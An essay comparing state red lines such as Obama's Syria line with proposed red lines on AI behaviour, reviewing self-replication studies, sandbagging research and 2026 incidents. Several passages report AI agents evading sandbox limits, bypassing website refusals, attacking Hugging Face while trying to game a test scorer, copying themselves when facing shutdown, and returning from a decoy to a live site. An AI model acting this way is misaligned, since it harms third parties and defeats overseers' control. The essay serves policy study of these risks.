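# Red lines on AI system behavior and red lines on state conduct

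## What red lines are and what they can forbid

A red line is a limit that someone has declared unacceptable to cross. Between states, the declaration usually comes with a threat to respond. Governments have drawn red lines around nuclear programs, chemical weapons and contested territory. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some officials have also applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. They want, for example, a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission and a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The launch ban restricts what governments may choose to do, whereas the ban on self-copying covers something an AI system might do without any person having chosen it.

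### Red lines between states

Foreign policy scholars treat the red line as a form of coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to make another government act or hold back. Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014), in *Crossing the Red Line*, describe it as a communication in which one state, the sender, specifies an action and warns another state, the target, that punishment or some other response may follow. A complete red line therefore has a limit, an addressee and a threatened response. The phrase is fairly new in diplomacy, but they remark that the practice is as old as threats. It assumes that the target can understand the threat, weigh it against the gain from acting, and stop, which nobody needed to spell out while both parties were governments.

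Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, the way a good safe discourages burglars. A red line can also demand a change, and then it tends to come with a deadline. In 1998, for example, Turkey demanded that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. According to Robinson and colleagues, success in every case depends on whether the target believes the threat and whether the punishment would hurt enough. A condition that gets less attention is that the target must also believe it will be spared the punishment if it stops short of the line, since otherwise it has little reason to stop. Strategists use the term "assurance" for convincing the target of this.

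The standard example is the American line on Syria's chemical weapons. On 20 August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama told reporters that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He addressed Bashar al-Assad's government and "other players on the ground". He vaguely threatened "enormous consequences", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012). Journalists soon shortened this to a ban on Syria using chemical weapons against its own people. ABC News pointed out in *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) that this was not quite what he had said.

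Obama's words about weapons "moving around" usually get too little notice. The Congressional Research Service, in *Syria's Chemical Weapons*, took him to mean that the United States might act if Damascus used its chemical weapons or lost control of them. So even the textbook red line covered, in part, an event that Assad might never have ordered. It was still addressed to people who could act on it, since the officers who guarded the stockpile could guard it better.

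The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022* lists the stages of the test. The first report of use dates from December 2012, when a poisonous gas allegedly killed seven people in Homs. In June 2013 the White House announced "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times, but no American strike followed. On 21 August 2013 a far larger attack hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Estimates put the number of victims at more than 1,000. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, but their mandate did not let them name the attacker. Relying on its own intelligence, the United States blamed the Assad government. Every threat of punishment depends on technical attribution, which means finding out which system or actor caused an event.

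The British Parliament voted against military action on 29 August, and two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve a strike first. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons and that the United States call off the strike. Syria agreed, and the last of its declared stockpile left the country by ship in June 2014. By then international inspectors had concluded that attackers in Syria had used chlorine gas.

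People still argue about whether the line failed. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, blames the American retreat for renewing Assad's political legitimacy and eroding Washington's influence in the Middle East. Yet he thinks Assad would probably have used far more sarin if Western governments had not mobilized. He also repeats a common complaint about this type of red line, that an adversary may read it as permission for everything short of it. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, leave open whether the policy was wise but say it was badly executed. Robinson and colleagues argue that an American strike would have been illegal under almost any scenario, and a target who knows that will discount the threat.

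The fairest reading is probably that the threat failed to prevent the crossing but then helped to secure a disarmament deal without being carried out. Both outcomes depended on Assad, who was able to hold back from an attack and to sign a treaty.

### The proposals for AI

The list that most later proposals build on comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior AI scientists from China and Western countries. They met in Beijing in March 2024, and the result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or the Beijing statement for short. Its five lines, in paraphrase, are these:

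1. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
2. It must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. It must not substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. It must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
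5. It must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the lines above.

Autonomous replication usually means that an AI system makes running copies of itself without human approval. Checking compliance with the other red lines depends on the one against deception, because a system that can deceive a regulator about its abilities can hide other violations too. Some red lines concern a system's capabilities and others its actions, and this difference affects how to judge whether a line has been crossed.

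Unlike the Syrian line, the list has no addressee and no threat. The grammatical subject of every item is the AI system. The scientists did attach an enforcement plan, under which governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. This would be a punishment of sorts, but it would fall on a state for having weak rules, regardless of what its AI systems had done. Tellingly, the scientists' Cold War precedent was the scientific and governmental coordination that helped avert a nuclear catastrophe, and they did not mention the nuclear threats.

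The idea reached the United Nations eighteen months later. On 22 September 2025, around the opening of the General Assembly's 80th session, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion essay on the OECD's AI policy site. By July 2026 there were more than 300 signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

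The organizers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They are more specific about enforcement. They imagine a binding treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body to verify compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. As evidence that this can work, they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared weapons.

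Governments have acted, but more slowly than the Global Call's deadline requires. In early September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 21 September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their tests and broken into other organizations' computers, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore a new institution that would set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Their declaration is not binding and names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. By late November the UN Secretary-General was asking for safeguards "within a year", in the words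 of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end well after the Global Call's deadline.

### Uses and behaviors

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides possible red lines into those on AI uses and those on AI behaviors. A use red line prohibits something people or governments do with an AI system. Its examples include delegating nuclear launch authority to AI, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. A behavior red line prohibits something an AI system does or can do, regardless of who asked for it. Examples include self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, and violations of what it calls the termination principle, a ban on systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing meaningful control over them. Loss of control here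 means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot promptly stop or correct it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of a council on the future of AI had drawn the same distinction in March 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). In their example, a person gives a legitimate task to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own to reach a goal. The agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if spying would help it finish the task. A rule against surveillance by users would not cover this case, because the user only asked for help and the agent chose surveillance as a means.

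The companion essay to the Global Call applies both kinds of red line to the same harm, an AI system watching a public street. Under a use red line, the system may be capable of this, but the law forbids people to deploy it for that purpose. Under a behavior red line, the developer must build the system so that it will not watch the street even when a user instructs it to do so for security. The essay compares behavior red lines to the safeguards that keep nuclear plants from melting down and aircraft from crashing. In line with this comparison, Russell and his co-authors would mostly punish forbidden uses afterwards, but for forbidden behaviors they would add design requirements before release.

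The companion essay moves from the comparison with engineering to a much stronger claim, that fines and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". This argument is incomplete. A fine cannot deter a runaway program, and after an irreversible disaster there may be nobody left to collect it. But the threat of a fine may lead the company that builds the program to take more care beforehand.

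The two categories also overlap more than their names suggest. The organizers of the Global Call list self-replication as a behavior, but the rule they sketch would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems capable of it, which are things companies do. The Beijing scientists applied nearly the same ban to the AI system itself. Because courts cannot summon an AI system, a red line on its behavior can have legal force only if it eventually becomes a rule for the people who develop, deploy or use it.

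Not every bad behavior makes a good red line. World Economic Forum council members say a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and applicable everywhere. They list nine candidates, from self-replication to discrimination, but concede that several don't fully meet these criteria. For example, countries define defamation differently, and what counts as effective advice on a weapon depends on what the person asking already knows.

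### A line for governments beside a line for machines

A single meeting between two governments produced both a limit that applied to each of them and came with no threat, and a red line of the familiar sort, a warning from one to the other. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, where they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point, and that Xi had also counted Taiwan among four "red lines" that must not be crossed.

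In the nuclear sentence, the leaders affirmed a need but did not promise anything or provide a way to check compliance. Still, each government knows it can comply by not handing the decision to a machine, and a breach would require someone in authority to choose to hand it over.

By comparison, an AI system would cross the Beijing line on replication if it copied itself from a company's data center onto servers in another country. A crossing is an event that falls under the prohibition, whether or not anyone intended it. In this example, no official ordered the copying, and the company may have been working hard to prevent it. A crossing that no government or developer decided to bring about is an unintended crossing, and the familiar logic of red lines does not obviously account for it.

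It is unclear whom a red line on AI system behavior would deter. Nobody can usefully threaten software with sanctions, so the threat has to fall on the developer or on the home state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer or over the computers from which the system acts. But neither of them chose to cross the line, so it is hard to say what they would do differently because of the threat.

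The next question is who is responsible for the damage. Investigators may be able to trace the copies to one system in one data center, which is technical attribution. Legal attribution is a separate step that means treating the conduct as the act of a state under international law. If legal attribution fails, the injured state may have to argue that the home state neglected its due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory.

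A threat may be the wrong instrument altogether. Assad had little to fear from his own sarin, but a government whose country loses control of a powerful AI system could easily be among the first victims, so it has reason to be cautious even without a foreign threat. States in that position might do better with a mutual safety agreement, in which each party limits a danger it fears for itself as well as for the others.

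## Whether a line is crossed by an ability, an action or a release

Some published red lines on AI behavior forbid an ability, some an action and some a release. In Beijing, the scientists of IDAIS wrote that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance. This bans an ability, so a system that can make such copies breaks the rule even if it never does. They also wrote that no system "should take actions" to increase its own power unduly. A system that could do this complies as long as it doesn't, because the rule bans only the action. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban a human act, such as developing or deploying a system with a dangerous ability. Here, "release" covers all such acts, whether a company builds the system, sells access to it or publishes it for anyone to download.

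| List | Red line | What the wording forbids | Who could breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Replication and self-improvement | An ability | The developer, by building a system that has it |
| IDAIS | Power-seeking | An action | The AI system |
| IDAIS | Weapons of mass destruction | An effect on what people can do | The AI system together with its user |
| IDAIS | Cyberattacks | An ability | The developer |
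| IDAIS | Deception | An ability | The developer, perhaps without knowing it |
| Global Call | Self-replication | Development and deployment | The developer or the deployer |
| Global Call | Systems that people cannot shut down | Development | The developer |
| Global Call | Cyberattack agents | Uncontrolled release | Whoever releases the agent |
| Global Call | Weapons of mass destruction | Deployment | The deployer |
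| Global Call | Nuclear launch, autonomous weapons | Delegation, deployment and use | Governments and armed forces |
| Global Call | Surveillance, impersonation, harm to children, mass persuasion | Deployment and use | Governments, companies and individuals |

All ten examples in the Global Call restrict people, even the four that its organizers list under AI behaviors.

Whether a red line refers to an ability, a release or an action determines when it is crossed and who can be held responsible. An ability can appear during training, before anyone has decided to use it or even noticed it. A release requires a person's decision, although that person may be wrong about what the system can do. An action may happen years later, on a computer the developer doesn't know about.

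### Self-replication in the laboratory

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the replication line (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested two AI agents, one running on a language model from Meta and the other on a model from Alibaba, and told each agent ten times to replicate itself on the computer it was running on. A trial succeeded only if it produced a separate copy that worked without the original. The Alibaba-based agent succeeded nine times and the Meta-based agent five times, and neither ever refused. In one of the failed trials, the agent shut down its own language model by mistake.

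A larger study followed in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Pan, Dai and colleagues. Of the 32 systems tested in ten trials each, 11 replicated themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

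Whether these results show that the systems crossed a red line depends on what the line bans. The title of the 2024 paper says the systems have already crossed it, while in the body Pan and colleagues write that the systems "do have the capability to surpass the red line". If the line bans an ability, the two statements mean the same thing, and the Fudan team is right. If it bans an action, being able to cross the line is different from having crossed it.

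The tests were also far from an unapproved act, because the researchers told the system to copy itself, supplied a machine powerful enough to run two copies, and did not try to stop the copying. Outside a laboratory, a system would have to start without being told, obtain expensive hardware, and keep the copy running after somebody noticed.

In one scenario from the 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found signs that people meant to shut it down. They report that in some runs it then copied itself without explicit instruction. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests of 21 agents in simulated workplaces, also without a direct order to replicate, and reports that the risk of replication was widespread but depended heavily on the setting. Copying without an order is closer to what an action line forbids, but the researchers built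 these situations to see whether copying would occur.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately. Its *RepliBench* covers four of them: obtaining the model's own files, acquiring money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. According to the institute, a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together. The tests are therefore better at showing that a system hasn't crossed an ability line than at showing that it has.

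According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, while two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models remained weakest at installing a copy on new machines, where the best model succeeded 46% of the time. In December 2025 the institute thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it knew of no evidence that models had tried it spontaneously. That lack of evidence is slightly at odds with the Fudan scenario, and the disagreement is probably about whether behavior counts as spontaneous when an experimenter has set up a situation that encourages it.

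The AI Security Institute defines self-replication as copying that nobody explicitly prompted, which is an action, but its scores measure an ability. When it presented RepliBench, the institute suggested that a lack of skill, more than a lack of motive, may keep models from escaping human control. If so, governments have reason to measure ability, because a government that waits for the forbidden action will learn of the danger when it is already hard to reverse.

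A newer experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), made the task harder by requiring the agent to break into a deliberately insecure test machine before installing anything on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Strictly speaking, these models did not copy themselves, because they could not reach their own files and installed a different, freely downloadable model instead. The downloadable models did copy themselves, in up to 33% of runs, and some of their copies went on to make further copies.

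Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it seeks to. They measured only capability, and their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Each refusal counts as compliance if the red line prohibits the act of replicating, but the refusals change little if it prohibits the ability to replicate, since GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the remaining runs.

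The words "copy itself" can mean several things. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes between duplicating a model's files, writing a program that trains a successor, and teaching a successor with the original model's output. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce that same program, and five succeeded. The tiny models were far less able than the models that wrote the programs, so they fall outside the Beijing ban, which covers only new systems of "similar or greater abilities". Hintze considers reproduction by teaching currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically.

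One of his failures shows how hard it is to determine whether a model has an ability. A safety filter at Anthropic blocked his direct request to Claude Opus 5.5, but it had not stopped the same model from writing such programs for him earlier as a coding assistant.

### A copy made on request

Suppose a customer rents two servers, runs a downloadable model on one, and tells it to set up a working copy of itself on the other. The model does so without further help. This is roughly what happened in the Fudan trials. Asking a human system administrator to copy the model would be unremarkable.

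An ability line was crossed when the developer finished a system that could do this unaided, before the customer made any request. The customer's permission doesn't change that, because the Beijing wording requires "explicit human approval and assistance" and the customer gave only approval. The system would have the same skill without permission, and only training it to refuse or denying it access to its own files would stand in the way. Read strictly, an ability line would therefore catch nearly any agent that is good at managing servers and can access its own files, which is a serious drawback in a rule about runaway machines.

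The customer's order matters much more under an action line. If the order counts as approval and the line requires nothing else, the copying did not cross it. But suppose the second server belongs to a hospital and the customer is a criminal. The criminal has approved the copying just as explicitly, and the Beijing scientists did not specify whose approval counts. This matters because experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worry more about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting on their own. An action line could require approval from the server's owner, which would cover the hospital case, where a person is plainly to blame.

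A release line is crossed when a developer publishes a model with a prohibited ability. A regulator still has to test for that ability, but the advantage is that the rule applies to a developer who can obey it. It is harder to decide how the rule should treat customers. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on a server has arguably deployed it, so a rule aimed at a handful of companies could end up covering everyone with enough hardware.

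### What "unduly" and "consistently" leave open

The Beijing line on power-seeking depends on the word "unduly". An agent that rents an extra server to finish a job on time has increased its resources, but its owner may welcome that. Deciding whether an increase is undue requires a baseline, and the obvious one is what the owner authorized. Investigators don't need to ask about motives to check whether the owner granted access to the server.

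The scientists, however, wrote of actions "to" increase power, which makes purpose relevant again. An agent deleting old files might find an administrator's password among them and use it to finish faster. It would then have more power than anyone gave it, but only as a by-product of deleting the files. If purpose matters, somebody has to establish what the agent was aiming at. Otherwise, a red line meant for catastrophic power grabs also covers this file cleanup.

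Experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 discussed bans that avoid the problem. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, one idea was to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services. Such a rule could be applied without knowing the system's goals. But it would also outlaw much ordinary business software, and participants warned that a capable model might get around it by persuading people to act on its behalf.

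In the red line on deception, the word "consistently" does not specify how often a system must mislead, or whom. Fooling a regulator once, just before release, could do more harm than fooling a designer every day for a month. The scientists did not mention intention here, so their line, taken literally, covers even a system that looks harmless because it makes unintentional mistakes in the test.

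Requiring intention would exclude honest mistakes, but someone would have to detect the intention. The AI Security Institute has tried to detect "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Models can do it when told to, and the institute's monitoring tools sometimes could not distinguish deliberate failure from honest error, especially on harder tasks. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests and found no model reasoning about an intent to underperform, though it concedes that its monitor may have missed some sandbagging. In a few cases, models identified that they were in a test and acted differently.

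Both lines can probably be drawn without requiring intention, though they would then catch some innocent cases. That seems acceptable for deception, because a system that reliably looks weaker when there are signs of a test than when there are none misleads a regulator whatever the explanation. It is harder to accept for power-seeking, because the overzealous cleaning job would count as a crossing unless the rule also set a minimum size for the power gained.

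### The objection that vague lines bind nobody

Critics of the Global Call say that most of its examples are not red lines. They argue that a red line needs a trigger everyone can recognize, followed by drastic action. Replication scores have risen gradually for years with no obvious point at which to stop, and some systems may already fit the description of facilitating weapons development. On this view, the list commits governments and companies to nothing, because they can all endorse it while having quite different prohibitions in mind.

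The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reply that the call was a first step and that definitions come next. They would let a technical body update the thresholds as the science changes. They admit that red lines on behavior have a gray area, but they deny that a threshold must be natural to be useful. Aviation and nuclear power work with a maximum tolerated chance of catastrophe, and a slightly different number would have worked as well. The organizers have also begun to add detail, and by July 2026 their cyber example named specific dangers, including agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

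This is a good answer to the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary, since speed limits are arbitrary too. It is less convincing on what the threshold would measure. A limit on aircraft accidents refers to crashes, which people can count, but a score of 60% on RepliBench doesn't mean a 60% chance of anything happening outside the test. Participants at the London meeting saw a related difficulty with self-improvement. According to The Future Society, they thought any limit chosen now would be contentious because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems.

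The organizers also argue that AI companies have begun to put the behavior lines into practice through their own safety policies. They quote OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their rules on replication while models' measured ability to replicate was rising. Anthropic at first treated this ability as one of its thresholds for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

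## Deliberate, careless and unforeseen crossings in the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and October 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computers, or tried to, without being told to. Whether they crossed a red line depends on its wording. Most did far less damage than the cyberattacks that the Beijing line describes. The line on power-seeking fits better if the owner's authorization is the baseline, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted. A plainer rule, that an AI agent must not enter a computer without permission from whoever runs it, covers nearly every case. It is easy to show that agents broke this rule but much harder to show what people knew beforehand, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether a threat would have changed anyone's mind.

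### Four grades of crossing

Crossings differ in how much any person decided:

1. Ordered by a government: an official instructs someone to bring the crossing about.
2. Knowingly risked: people who could prevent the crossing see that it may well happen and go ahead anyway.
3. Careless: those people don't see it coming, but a competent developer in their position would have.
4. Not reasonably foreseeable: even a competent developer taking ordinary care would have missed it.

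Obama wanted to prevent a deliberate choice in Syria, and only a crossing that someone orders is that kind of choice. Crossings that people knowingly risk, carelessly allow or could not foresee are all unintended.

If somebody ordered the crossing, the evidence will be in the instructions, which for an AI agent include the task that somebody typed in. To prove that the risk was known, investigators need messages or minutes from before the event in which people who could have stopped the system discuss the danger. Evidence of carelessness includes neglected precautions, such as a monitor that the developer owned but didn't switch on, or an alert that somebody dismissed. A developer that claims the crossing was unforeseeable would have to show that there were no such warnings and that its ordinary safeguards were running.

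Nearly all of this evidence is on the developer's computers. The victim sees an intrusion, which may look much the same whether an officer ordered it or an AI agent did it unintentionally. Governments therefore have reason to fear that someone will mistake an accident for an attack.

The grade also depends on how broadly one describes the event. Many people can foresee that an agent with strong hacking skills and a task it can't complete will try to break into something, even if almost nobody can foresee the exact chain of software flaws it will use. The broader description is the fairer test, since a precaution like monitoring works whichever route the agent takes. One event can also deserve different grades for different parties, because a developer may be careless about something that its home state had no means of knowing.

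### The Medicare portal

The case with the fullest official record comes from Australia. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine as part of a test. Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, and that it was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the Medicare website refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

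The agent opened non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and its security team had a record of it by 12 August. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August and counts 84 days from the break-in to 10 September, when OpenAI told the Australian government. OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to discover the break-in and about four more to disclose it. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive,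 Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, found it a day and a half later. They took the website offline on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. Much of the anger in Canberra was about OpenAI's silence, but the government itself then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, which heard about the incident on 19 September.

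Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman and wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion. Albanese set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the people affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had by then notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about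 similar incidents.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. Technical attribution rested entirely on OpenAI's own admission, which is a problem for any government that wants to back a red line with a threat.

The break-in falls somewhere between careless and not reasonably foreseeable. In OpenAI's favor, this may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, and a request for health statistics does not sound dangerous. But OpenAI gave an agent internet access without the safeguards that its customers' agents have. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that another OpenAI agent had tried to breach a government website in May, also while fetching data. That attempt became public only in September, though, and it is unclear whether anyone at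 OpenAI had noticed it by June. "Careless" is probably the better label, but only slightly. The four weeks of silence were deliberate, because people at OpenAI decided on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had more warning of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran with reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of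 them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, no person directed the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks that were impossible. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into those of their own developer, OpenAI. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring.

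OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the Axios article together give the order of events before the attack:

- On 12 May an agent in training left the first note asking other agents for help.
- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test need not stop.
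- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed testing.
- By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July.

The decision of 27 June, when people saw a warning and let the run continue, is better graded as careless than as knowingly risked if OpenAI's account is right. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. On that account, others in the company had the knowledge, but the people who could have acted on it did not. Someone who thinks a company knows whatever any of its teams knows would grade the decision more harshly. OpenAI seems to have been unsure how much to concede. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an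 earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have".

Outsiders can't easily check who knew what. METR and its Redwood colleague spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents, but the company's detection and response were outside their remit. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators also admit that, while drafting it, they were conscious that they might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. The evidence needed to distinguish carelessness from a known risk comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has the most to lose, though this doesn't make the account false.

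The strongest point against OpenAI is that it failed to use a precaution it already had. It had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the previously unknown software flaws that the agents used, but monitoring could have flagged reasoning such as "this is arguably unauthorized" without anyone predicting how the attack would work.

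Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. By then, Hugging Face had spent five days treating an accident as a crime by unknown people. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

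OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents.

### Other companies and other targets

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI's, also broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls the Gemini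 breach the first known case of an AI leaving a test to enter real systems, although Anthropic's cases go back further.

A misconfigured test is close to a textbook case of carelessness, since the people who set it up could have checked it. But several companies made comparable mistakes within a few months, which suggests that the industry's ordinary standard of care was low and lets a developer argue that it did what everyone did. The same series of mistakes also made that defense untenable from July. Once the Hugging Face attack was public, no developer could call it unforeseeable that an agent under test might break out and attack a third party.

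In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, tested how far agents would go by telling them to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly instructing them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organization that owns the mathematics test, for administrators' passwords and confidential results. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents detected the swap and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

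Nobody told these agents to hack anything. But the researchers designed an impossible task to provoke extreme persistence, three months after the Hugging Face incident, and left a route to the internet open. In doing so, they came close to knowingly risking a crossing. Moving the agents to a copy of the website was a precaution that counts in the researchers' favor, though they did it after the agents had started on the real one. The grade depends on what the researchers wrote down before 20 October about where the agents might go.

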